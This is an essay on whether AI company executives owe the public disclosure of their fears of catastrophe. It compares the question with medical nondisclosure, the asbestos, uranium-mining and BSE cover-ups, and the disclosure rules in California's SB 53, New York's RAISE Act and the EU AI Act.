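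### Tailoring warnings to avoid nocebo effects

If a warning can cause the side effect it describes, a doctor who lists every possible symptom may harm patients. In *To tell the truth, the whole truth, may do patients harm*, Wells and Kaptchuk (2012) therefore propose "contextualized informed consent," in which the doctor adjusts the warning to the possible side effects, the patient and the diagnosis. Patients prone to nocebo effects would hear about effects specific to the drug but not vague symptoms such as dizziness, nausea and drowsiness. Wells and Kaptchuk do not think this hides the truth, because what the doctor says partly determines how often patients have these symptoms.

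*When Respecting Autonomy Is Harmful* (2017) offers guidelines that permit withholding information where a nocebo effect is likely. Howick (2020) argues in *Unethical informed consent caused by overlooking poorly measured nocebo effects* that ignoring these effects can make consent unethical.

Bromwich objects that the drug may still cause some of the vague symptoms directly, so a doctor who leaves them out may be hiding a real risk. Patients often give such symptoms as a reason for stopping their medication, which suggests that the risk matters to them. Withholding the symptoms may also fail in practice, because anxious patients are especially likely to look up the drug. When they find what the doctor left out, they may think he is incompetent or has a conflict of interest. Some anxious patients might do better with therapy that teaches them to interpret symptoms less fearfully.

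It is better to ask patients before withholding information from them. *The Nocebo Effect* describes authorized concealment, in which the doctor explains the nocebo effect and offers to leave out mild, temporary side effects. In an online experiment, *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients' Need for Information About Antidepressants*, most patients wanted to hear about every possible side effect, but they accepted a tailored list once they knew about the nocebo effect. *Authorized Concealment and Authorized Deception* (Blease, 2015) warns that even well-meant secrets are likely to induce nocebo effects, presumably because patients who know something is missing may imagine it.

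Authorized concealment meets most of Bromwich's objections because the patient controls what she hears. But it provides very little support for keeping quiet about a catastrophe, because the patient must agree to the concealment and the doctor must still disclose any serious danger.

### Bad news with no decision attached

Theodore Dalrymple (2011), in *Paternalistic over-ride*, describes a case that Augustine discussed in the fifth century. A man is very ill, his son has died, and the news might harm him. Augustine sympathized with people who would hide the death but thought they should not lie about it. He argued that Scripture forbade lying, and that if people could lie for good causes, lying would soon spread and make it harder for people to trust one another.

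The father has no treatment to consent to that depends on this news, so his case separates the arguments that need a treatment choice from those that apply to anyone:

| Argument | Does it need a treatment choice? | How it applies to the father |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, as a right to consent | Yes | It doesn't apply |
| Autonomy, as running one's own life | No | He may want to mourn or change his will |
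| Buchanan on whole-life judgments | No | His family must judge what the truth is worth to him |
| Bok on trust and bias | No | He may find out and stop trusting them |
| Lipkin on misunderstanding | No | It is weak, because he knows what death is |
| Harm from the news itself | No | It is the best reason for silence |
| Fear that prevents a free choice | Yes | It doesn't apply |
| A right not to know | No | It applies only if he has asked not to hear |
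| Contextualized consent | Yes | It doesn't apply |

Someone who hears that an AI executive fears human extinction is in some ways closer to the father than to a surgical patient, because they aren't being asked to consent to treatment. The argument from consent therefore doesn't apply to an executive who keeps this fear from the public, but Buchanan's and Bok's arguments still do. The executive also can't justify his silence by saying that panic would impair someone's choice of treatment, so he has to argue that the news itself would do harm.

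The father's loss is certain and he can't reverse it. The executive's forecast may be wrong, and sharing it would then frighten people for nothing. But the catastrophe he fears has not happened yet, and people who know about it may be able to help prevent it.

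## Employers and governments that kept quiet to avoid alarm

People who hear of a danger in time may be able to avoid it or make someone reduce it. In three well-documented cases, an employer or a government kept a danger from the people exposed to it, reasoning much as a doctor might that those people would be happier not knowing or would take the news badly. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville did not tell workers what their X-rays showed. The US Public Health Service did not warn uranium miners about radiation, and British ministers assured the public that beef was safe. But these bodies had much more to lose than a doctor usually does if people reacted to the news.

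### The asbestos workers

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral whose dust can cause cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Doctors in England reported the first case of asbestosis in 1906, and by 1930 British studies strongly suggested that the dust caused lung disease. Calhoun and Hiller's *Coping with Insidious Injuries* describes how, from the early 1930s, the danger became steadily clearer to executives at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company.

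In 1949 Kenneth Smith, who ran the company's medical department in Canada, studied its workers and found that some had asbestosis and did not know it. He noted that the disease was irreversible and that the company would eventually pay each man compensation. But he thought the company should not tell a man until the disease disabled him, so that he could "live and work in peace and the company can benefit" from his experience. Richards quoted the passage in the Washington Post (*New Data on Asbestos Indicate Cover-Up of Effects on Workers*, 1978) after lawyers for sick workers obtained company files.

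Smith gave both the worker's peace of mind and the company's benefit as reasons for silence. The first was a common reason when most doctors hid cancer diagnoses, but the second is not a medical reason. Even the first would fail the test in *Canterbury*, because Smith did not suggest that the news would seriously harm any of the men, and he applied the same policy to everyone who could still work.

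A worker who knew he had asbestosis could have acted on the news, though Smith may have thought it was useless to a man with an incurable disease. Asbestosis gets worse with further exposure, so the worker could have looked for a job away from the dust. He could also have claimed compensation, or told his own doctor what he had been breathing. Telling his doctor mattered because even the outside physician for one Johns-Manville plant reportedly did not know until 1972 that the plant used asbestos.

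Reba Rudkin, who worked at the company's plant in Pittsburg, California, for 29 years, developed a lung disease and sued. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, he alleged that the company had concealed the state of his health and so prevented proper treatment. In 1980 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Johns Manville Corporation v. Superior Court* that workers' compensation law barred him from suing over the original illness, but that he could sue if the company's fraudulent concealment had made it worse. The court accepted that hiding a disease can be a separate injury from causing it, though it was ruling on allegations that Rudkin had not proved.

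Executives wrote more frankly than Smith about the company's interests. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of a rival firm, Raybestos-Manhattan, told Johns-Manville's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, that "the less said about asbestos the better off we are." Brown agreed. He had also asked a researcher to soften a study of asbestos workers before publication, insisting that he wanted no facts changed, only that nothing unfavorable appear "in darker tones than the circumstances justify." The companies' later conduct makes it harder to read this as a reasonable request not to exaggerate. They paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State on condition that they could decide whether to publish the results. In a letter from about 1948, now in the online archive ToxicDocs, one of the funders called the findings on tumors inconclusive and wanted the whole paragraph about them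 deleted.

Smith, who became the company's medical director, did not always favor silence. He testified in 1976 that he had warned executives in 1952 about the danger to insulation workers, and that the company's medical staff had proposed warning labels around that time. Johns-Manville did not add labels until 1964, the year independent researchers in New York published clear evidence of the danger. Another company official testified that until 1971 the company did not tell workers when their physical examinations showed signs of asbestosis or lung cancer. A lawyer for the company denied that the documents showed any effort to withhold information.

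The silence became expensive for Johns-Manville. Workers and their families filed 159 new lawsuits against the company in 1976 and 792 in 1978, and in 1982 it sought bankruptcy protection while still solvent. Calhoun and Hiller argue that the threat of such lawsuits can perversely give managers a reason to say less. That reason grows stronger the longer a company keeps quiet. If Johns-Manville had told its workers the truth in 1965, for example, it would also have had to explain why it had not told them in 1949.

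### The uranium miners

In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear weapons program, offered to buy all the uranium ore that American miners could produce. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in mines in Arizona, Colorado, New Mexico and Utah. *Once Upon a Mine* quotes the Navajo miner George Tutt, who remembered feeling lucky to have a job he could walk to.

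In 1879 two researchers found that miners in the mountains between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic were dying of lung cancer. Some scientists blamed radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of uranium ore. The Public Health Service began studying American uranium mines in 1949, at Colorado's request. Duncan Holaday, the engineer in charge, wrote in February 1950 that radon levels in four mines on the Navajo reservation were "beyond all expectations" and that the mines needed controls as soon as possible. In 1951 other scientists showed that radioactive particles from decaying radon stick to dust and stay in the lungs. The finding raised estimates of the dose to the lungs 76-fold, enough to explain the European cancers.

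These facts come from *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter in the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a federal body that reviewed Cold War radiation research. The Public Health Service had no right to enter privately owned mines, so its researchers got in by agreeing with the owners not to "alarm the miners." Holaday said researchers made the same bargain in every industrial survey he knew of. He also testified in 1983 that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing."

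According to *Begay v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 1984), the bargain was made because officials feared that many miners would quit, that others would be hard to hire "because of fear of cancer," and that uranium production would suffer. A doctor who stayed silent for such a reason would be acting on the fear that a patient might refuse, which Robinson ruled out as a justification. The miners' fear would also have been well founded, since radiation in some mines was more than a thousand times the level that the Public Health Service recommended.

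The researchers did tell miners about abnormal results from their own medical examinations and referred them to doctors, which is more than Johns-Manville did. They also told the mine owners and state officials about the radon and urged them to ventilate the mines. But lung cancer takes ten years or more to appear, so a miner with a normal examination had learned nothing about the main danger. A 1952 press release about the study opened by announcing that the researchers had found "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity." This was literally true but misleading, because the industry was only a few years old.

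Courts and investigators disagree about when the warnings began. In *Begay v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit said that the Public Health Service did not warn the miners even after 1959, when its own figures began to show more lung cancer deaths than expected. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found a pamphlet from late 1959 that mentioned lung cancer and suggested ventilating the mines. The pamphlet was a warning, but it left out the size of the risk and the deaths in Europe, so it was too vague to help a miner decide whether to keep working there.

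A miner who knew the risk could have demanded ventilation or quit, although many had few other jobs to go to. The committee thought that publicity might have led some owners to ventilate their mines earlier, and the AEC's handling of beryllium supports this. Workers who handled beryllium for nuclear weapons fell ill soon after exposure, and so did people who lived near one of the plants. After newspapers reported the illnesses in 1948, the AEC set exposure limits, and nobody first exposed after that developed the disease. The AEC's legal authority was doubtful in both industries. The committee thought the main difference was that beryllium made people ill quickly enough to alarm the public.

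By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, when about 75 would normally have been expected to. Better warnings alone would not have prevented all of the roughly 335 extra deaths, because the mines also needed ventilation. The District Court and the committee both thought ventilation would have been fairly cheap, but a Colorado mining official reportedly said in 1960 that 98% of the mines would have to suspend work to meet a proposed limit.

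More than 200 Navajo miners and relatives of dead miners sued the government in *Begay*, and lost. Federal law does not let people sue the government over officials' policy judgments, and the trial and appeals courts both held that the decision not to warn was such a judgment. Neither court held that the decision was right. The trial judge accepted that the study met the ethical standards of its time, but wrote that the tragedy "cries for redress," and the appeals court agreed. In 1990 Congress created a program that paid $100,000 to miners with certain lung diseases. According to Texas Public Radio (2025), the program paid $2.6 billion to 41,000 claimants before it expired in 2024, and Congress revived it in 2025. The claimants included people exposed to fallout from nuclear tests.

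The trial judge attributed the government's choices partly to its urgent need for uranium. ACHRE found no record that officials had relied on national security as a reason to leave the mines unventilated, and Holaday denied that anyone had told him to hold back because of it. National security may have helped the government's case in court without having been the officials' actual reason.

The best defense of the researchers is that a study on the owners' terms was better than no study, since its results could eventually protect other miners. Some members of the committee thought the researchers should have refused the bargain, even if that ended the study. Others thought they should have accepted it and then broken their promise when the danger became clear. The second option had some legal support, because a federal regulation allowed the surgeon general to release confidential findings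 to prevent a "grave danger to the public health." On either view, the researchers were wrong to accept the bargain and then stay silent.

### Mad cow disease

Officials in Britain had much less evidence of danger. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds in the 1980s because cattle ate feed made from other animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it. The government took precautions in case they could, including a 1989 ban on cattle brains and spinal cords in human food. On March 20, 1996, it announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

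By October 2000, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying of the new disease. That month, the BSE Inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, published its report. According to its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not lie; it believed the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction." The inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake.

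*Whitehall condemned over BSE* (Brown and Jones, 2000) quotes a blunter line from the full report, that officials and ministers took an approach "whose object was sedation." The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* reports that many of them could see that a risk existed but felt "in their heart of hearts" that nothing would happen. Some statements went further than this belief could support, since a risk can be remote and still be conceivable. Stephen Dorrell, a former health secretary, had said there was "no conceivable risk" from British beef. He later admitted to the BBC that this was a mistake (*Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*, 2000).

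The silence weakened the government's own precautions, because officials had not explained the possible risk to humans even to the people who carried out and enforced the rules. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule about spinal cords is a formality will probably follow it less carefully than one who thinks a mistake could kill somebody. If members of the public had known about the possible risk, they could have eaten less beef or asked harder questions about enforcement. It is hard to say how many infections this would have prevented, because the disease takes years to appear and some people may have caught it before anyone suspected a danger.

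Of the three cases, BSE offers the weakest evidence of a conflict of interest. The Telegraph describes officials who feared that an "irrational" public response would destroy the beef industry. Yet the inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favoring farmers over consumers, and that most of those responsible for handling BSE before March 1996 "emerge with credit." An official who thought consumers' fears were baseless would have seen no conflict between calming them and protecting the industry.

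According to the inquiry, the public felt betrayed after the 1996 announcement and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. The industry also suffered badly, as officials had feared, but people were reacting to probable human deaths after years of reassurance. Their reaction does not show how they would have responded in 1990 to a minister who said that the risk was probably small but that nobody could rule it out. The inquiry recommended that advisory committees not water down their risk assessments to avoid alarming people. The government set up the Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis, and Just Food credits the agency with giving the independent advice that had been missing.

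### Who would have paid for the reaction

A doctor who tells a patient about a risk may lose a fee if the patient refuses treatment. Johns-Manville would have lost experienced workers and paid compensation sooner. If uranium miners had quit, the mine owners would have lost labor and the AEC would have lost ore. If people had stopped eating beef, farmers would have lost sales and ministers would have faced an angry industry. In the asbestos, uranium and beef cases, the people who judged whether others could bear the news, or the organizations they depended on, stood to lose if those others acted on it.

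An employer or government that fears alarm can easily mistake a reaction that harms its interests for an irrational one. A miner who quits because the work may give him lung cancer is not panicking, but his departure costs the mine as much as if he were. Sincere people can make this mistake too, because Bok's point that deceivers overrate their own good will also applies to them. Silence also keeps anyone from finding out whether people would have panicked, and research on disasters suggests that mass panic is rare.

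A doctor who stays silent only because a patient is fragile can still tell a relative, so one test of these institutions' motives is whom else they told. The Public Health Service told the mine owners, among others, about the radon, but the owners would have had to pay for ventilation. Nobody seems to have told a union or the miners' families. The British government didn't even tell the people enforcing its precautions. Concern for fragile people was probably not the only reason for the silence.

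These cases became well known because people died and lawyers or investigators then obtained the records. An official who kept quiet about a danger that never materialized would probably not face an inquiry. The cases therefore show how a conflict of interest can distort a judgment about what people can bear, but not how often it does.

### How a forecast about AI differs

Johns-Manville had X-rays of individual workers. The Public Health Service had radon measurements and the history of the European mines, though few if any American miners had yet died of lung cancer. An executive who fears an AI catastrophe has only a forecast, though it may be based partly on worrying test results from the company's models.

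The BSE officials are a closer comparison, because they too faced a danger that might not exist. But they believed the risk was remote, so their reassurances mostly matched their beliefs. An executive who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 25% does not have that defense if he reassures the public. If he stays silent, he is not misleading people as directly as Dorrell did, although they may take his silence to mean he is not worried.

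People in the historical cases could also have done more to protect themselves. A miner could leave the mine, and a shopper could buy chicken instead of beef. Individuals have no similar way to avoid human extinction. The public can reduce such a risk mainly through political action, such as supporting regulation, which works only if many people take part. Political pressure can still protect people who cannot avoid a danger on their own, as it did when newspapers reported the beryllium deaths, although those reporters could point to people who had already died.

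Finally, an AI company has a less obvious motive for silence than the asbestos companies, which had no reason to exaggerate the danger of their product. An AI company might lose customers or face stricter laws if its leaders sound frightened, but it might also attract investors by making its technology seem powerful, or favor rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Amodei has warned that AI companies could end up like tobacco companies if they hide the dangers of their products. Because sounding alarmed can help a company as well as hurt it, an executive who would benefit from keeping people calm may still be silent for another reason.

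An AI company's chief executive also has a different relationship with the people he withholds information from. Johns-Manville employed the workers whose lungs it examined, the Public Health Service invited miners to its clinics, and British ministers answered to the voters they were reassuring. Most people who might die in an AI catastrophe have never worked for an AI company, been its patients or voted for its chief executive.

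## Whether AI executives owe the public a duty like a doctor's

An AI executive who has no duty to tell the public what he believes needs no privilege to keep quiet, so a critic of his silence must show where such a duty would come from. A doctor's duty to disclose has four main grounds: the patient trusts the doctor, depends on him for information, puts her body in his care, and must consent before he may treat her.

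### Trust, reliance and power

A doctor who accepts a patient agrees to act for that patient's good. AI companies do not normally make such a commitment to the public, though OpenAI came close when it declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first, and a trustee who hid a serious danger from a beneficiary would normally be breaking that duty. A court probably would not enforce OpenAI's statement on the public's behalf, but the public could fairly treat it as a promise.

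Robinson thought patients relied almost completely on their doctors for information. The public relies on AI executives in the same way, but to a lesser extent. People don't depend on any one executive for the general case that advanced AI is dangerous, because they can read it in a book. But outsiders can't see how an unreleased model behaved in a company's tests. California's new law, SB 53, is partly a response to this problem. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on AI companies to disclose evidence about risk because they hold much of the relevant expertise.

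The public's reliance on AI executives therefore supports a duty to share evidence better than a duty to share opinions, but the two are hard to separate. If an executive became frightened by his company's test results, his opinion may be the only sign of those results that outsiders could get.

A surgeon's power over the patient's body matters because he can injure or kill the patient. AI companies don't operate on anyone, but a company whose product might kill everyone has that power too. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5.

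Häggström sees three differences between Altman's situation and the driver's. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are far larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three make Altman's obligation to hold back even greater than the driver's. The second is debatable, because the possible benefits of AI are also far larger than five minutes saved. The world's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't show that the release was safe, since the family would also survive 99 jumps out of 100.

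Unlike an executive who thinks AI is harmless, one who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can't say that he isn't exposing anyone to a grave risk, at least if his own company's models are part of what worries him. His best answer is that others would build the technology anyway, and that a careful company lowers the overall risk. That may be true, but it only justifies building the technology, and people can't judge whether it is a good reason to do so unless they know how large he thinks the danger is.

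### A risk nobody can refuse

A surgeon can respect one patient's refusal of an operation and still operate on others, but an AI company can't exempt one person from a risk of human extinction. If anyone refuses to accept that risk, the company must either stop creating it for everyone or expose that person to it anyway.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not suit decisions about whole groups. He was responding to people who wanted to extend it from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business. Häggström summarizes one of his objections, which is a dilemma. If everyone affected by a project had a veto, nobody could carry out a large project. But a weaker right would not be informed consent, because in Hansson's words it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out." If everyone in the world had a veto over an AI project, there would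 be eight vetoes even if only one person in a billion objected.

Hansson also objected that a company often can't identify exactly who its project will affect. This problem matters less for extinction, which would affect everyone, although small children and future generations can't consent.

His main objection was that consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. Suppose an AI company disclosed its leaders' fears on the day it released a model, and the whole world then voted on the release. Voters could no longer choose slower training or a different design. Anyone who accepts this objection should want executives to disclose their fears earlier than a consent rule would require.

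Hansson accepted that consent might still apply to a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. For instance, a subscriber can agree to let a chatbot company store her conversations. But she can't escape an extinction risk by canceling her subscription, so her agreement to the company's terms doesn't cover that risk.

Consent has similar limits within medicine. In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls it "useless" for choosing public health policies, because these have to be the same for everyone. A city can't supply each household with water of the purity it prefers. Vaccination is a partial exception, because British parents may refuse it for their children. Refusing carried little risk at first, because other children's vaccinations protected the unvaccinated, but that protection weakened as more parents refused.

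O'Neill thinks consent matters because it gives patients reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. She argues that protecting autonomy can't be the main reason it matters, since consent procedures protect timid, conventional choices just as much as independent ones. On her account, people already have a duty not to deceive, and asking for consent is one way to meet it. An AI executive who makes decisions for a whole population can't ask everyone for consent, but he still has that duty. Her argument is therefore easier to apply to him than an argument based on patient autonomy.

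The duty not to coerce is harder to apply. Exposing people to a danger they can't refuse resembles coercion, but so does quarantine, which most people accept in an epidemic.

Another philosopher, Jukka Varelius, replied to Hansson that collective consent need not always involve a veto. Where a veto is inappropriate, he would give each person a say in proportion to what she has at stake. If a factory would pollute one street, the people on that street would have more say than the rest of the town. Extinction would kill nearly everyone, so everyone would have a roughly equal say, as in something like a vote.

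### Owing people an account

Some ethicists hold that whoever imposes a serious burden on people without their consent owes them an explanation. *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* describes a framework by the bioethicist James Childress and others. Under it, a public health program may override liberty or privacy only if the program works, its benefits outweigh the infringement, no less troubling alternative exists, the infringement is as small as possible, and officials explain and justify it to the public. An AI company has no public authority to expose people to danger, so it can hardly owe them less of an explanation than a health department does.

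Applied to an executive's beliefs, the argument is:

1. Someone who exposes people to a grave risk without their consent should be able to justify it to them.
2. They can't judge his justification without knowing how large he thinks the risk is.
3. So he owes them his estimate.

The second premise is more open to dispute. A factory owner can justify his emissions with measurements, and his neighbors don't need to know how he feels about them. But nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, so an AI executive's justification has to rely heavily on judgment. If his estimate of 10% affects how fast his company trains new models or how much it spends on safety, the company can't fully explain those decisions without disclosing it. If the estimate is a passing worry that never affects what he does, the argument gives him little reason to publish it.

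The simplest way for an AI company to account to the public is to publish its evidence and reasons so that outsiders can criticize them. Häggström thinks companies also need the collective consent of the population, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that none of this existed. Even a well-run election would be an imperfect substitute for consent, because voters in one country would be accepting a risk for people everywhere else.

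Voters can't be well informed if the people who know most about the risk hide what they think. A defender of public silence could reply that an executive can warn legislators and regulators in confidence, much as a doctor might tell a relative. That is better than telling nobody, but if officials ignore the warning, voters who never heard about it can't hold them responsible.

A more modest substitute for consent is a right to be warned. This right is strongest when people can act on the warning, as uranium miners could have by leaving the mine. It is therefore a stronger reason to disclose specific dangers, such as a flaw in a model that hospitals use, than to disclose general forecasts.

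### What the law requires in late 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The state has already opened a registration portal, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November. AEI's *Regulating the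 Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The California and New York laws apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under that framework. These documents do not have to include a chief executive's private estimate of the risk unless it is part of a formal assessment.

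Both laws define catastrophic risk more broadly than this subject usually requires. Their definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. But the definition covers only risks from the developer's own work, so it excludes an executive's fears about a rival's model or AI in general.

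The rule that comes closest to covering an executive's beliefs applies to what companies say. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same wording.

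Suppose the chief executive of a large AI company believes that its next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If he never mentions this, he does not break the false-statement rule. If he announces on the company's behalf that the model poses no catastrophic risk, the company has probably broken it. If he tells a podcast that he sleeps well at night, the answer is less clear, because he is describing his feelings rather than the model. Good faith alone would not excuse a reassurance like Stephen Dorrell's about British beef, because the executive would also need reasonable grounds for it.

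In California, only the attorney general can enforce the rule, and only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. New York's law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it gives members of the public no new right to sue.

A rule against misleading statements may encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk by not discussing it. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect an executive who shares an honest forecast and explains how unsure he is. But a cautious lawyer might still advise him to say nothing, and securities law and the fear of lawsuits can give companies other reasons to stay silent.

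California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Preventing fear is not a listed reason, though a company might claim that a frightening assessment would endanger public safety by causing panic. The company would still have to describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules are closer to the British regulator's rules for delaying disclosure than to therapeutic privilege, because readers would usually know that something was missing.

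Some information goes only to the government. Large developers must regularly send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. These reports are exempt from public records laws. Both states' laws therefore give some support to an executive who thinks it is enough to tell regulators in confidence.

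SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. But the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they do not cover disclosures to the press. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from their bill altogether, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

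An employee who knew that the chief executive was privately frightened could not report him just for keeping quiet. She might have a case if he had also told the public that the company's models were safe, since that could violate the false-statement rule. California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, according to ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so tips like hers matter.

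The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since August 2026. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The Commission can demand information from a company and fine it for a misleading answer. This amounts to a duty to answer regulators' questions truthfully, but it doesn't extend to questions from the public.

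| Law | Status in December 2026 | Misleading statements | Must leaders publish their beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Bans them when they concern catastrophic risk from the company's models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same rule, with higher fines for repeat violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Penalizes misleading information given to regulators | No |

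### Deceiving, answering and volunteering

The duty not to deceive has the strongest support. It does not depend on any of the four grounds of the doctor's duty, because people owe it even to strangers. O'Neill and Bok defend it, and California already enforces a narrow version. The duty also rules out statements that are true but misleading, like the 1952 press release about the uranium miners. An executive who thinks catastrophe is 25% likely but publicly dismisses it as science fiction breaks this duty, even if he means to be kind.

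A duty to answer truthfully when asked also has good support. Even under the old English rule, which let doctors leave out a great deal, Lord Bridge thought they must answer direct questions truthfully. Under O'Neill's similar model of consent, doctors should give patients a limited amount of accurate information and an easy way to get more. An executive can't give an interview to everyone who wants one, and he may refuse to discuss trade secrets or security. But if a legislator or a reporter asks whether he fears a catastrophe, he should either say what he thinks or openly decline to answer, because an evasive answer that makes him sound unworried is deceptive.

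Robinson required doctors to volunteer information partly because patients may not know which questions to ask. That reason is weaker for an AI executive's fear of a catastrophe, which anyone can think to ask about. But nobody can ask about an alarming test result that they don't know exists. Companies therefore have a strong duty to volunteer evidence of grave danger that only they hold, and a somewhat weaker duty to disclose the estimates that guide their decisions.

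An executive has much less of a duty to volunteer every private fear about the future of AI. But if his earlier statements have led people to think he is unworried, staying silent would maintain that false impression, and the duty not to deceive would require him to correct it.

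## What AI leaders have said about catastrophe and how the public reacted

An executive's past statements determine whether he has a false impression to correct. Leaders of the largest AI companies have said for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe, though some at first said so only in private. The idea reached a mass audience in September 2026, when warnings from inside Anthropic spread around the world in a few days.

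### From private worry to public statement

In early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A US senator quoted this to him at a hearing in May 2023 and asked about his biggest nightmare, suggesting it might be job losses. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong."

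His first answer was evasive, intentionally or not. But he almost certainly wasn't trying to spare anyone a shock, because the senator had just read his view about extinction aloud.

Two weeks later Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, along with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In its introduction, the center says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that some industry leaders had until then expressed their concerns only in private.

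Those leaders had probably been more afraid of looking foolish than of frightening people. A short statement with many famous signatures protects each signer from ridicule but can still frighten the public, so a leader who had kept quiet for the public's sake would have had good reason not to sign.

According to Axios, the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The public can therefore find this belief elsewhere even if an executive hides that he shares it.

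Amodei argued against silence in a November 2025 interview with CBS News, comparing AI companies that don't discuss the dangers of their products to tobacco companies and opioid makers. He also said he hoped AI could fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years, so he evidently thought he could describe the danger and still promote the technology. His comparison is about companies that stay silent for profit. It applies less clearly to an executive who stays silent out of kindness, though the Johns-Manville doctor who hid asbestosis from workers cited both profit and kindness in the same memo.

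### Reasons for saying less

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also urged people to "avoid doomerism" when they warn about AI, by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the loudest and had called for extreme measures without enough evidence, which made a backlash inevitable. By 2025, politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, even though the danger was closer.

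Amodei argues here for a sober tone, and his reason is political. He wants people to still take the warnings seriously when the mood changes. He does not suggest that fear would harm readers, and he discusses the risks publicly and at length in the essay itself.

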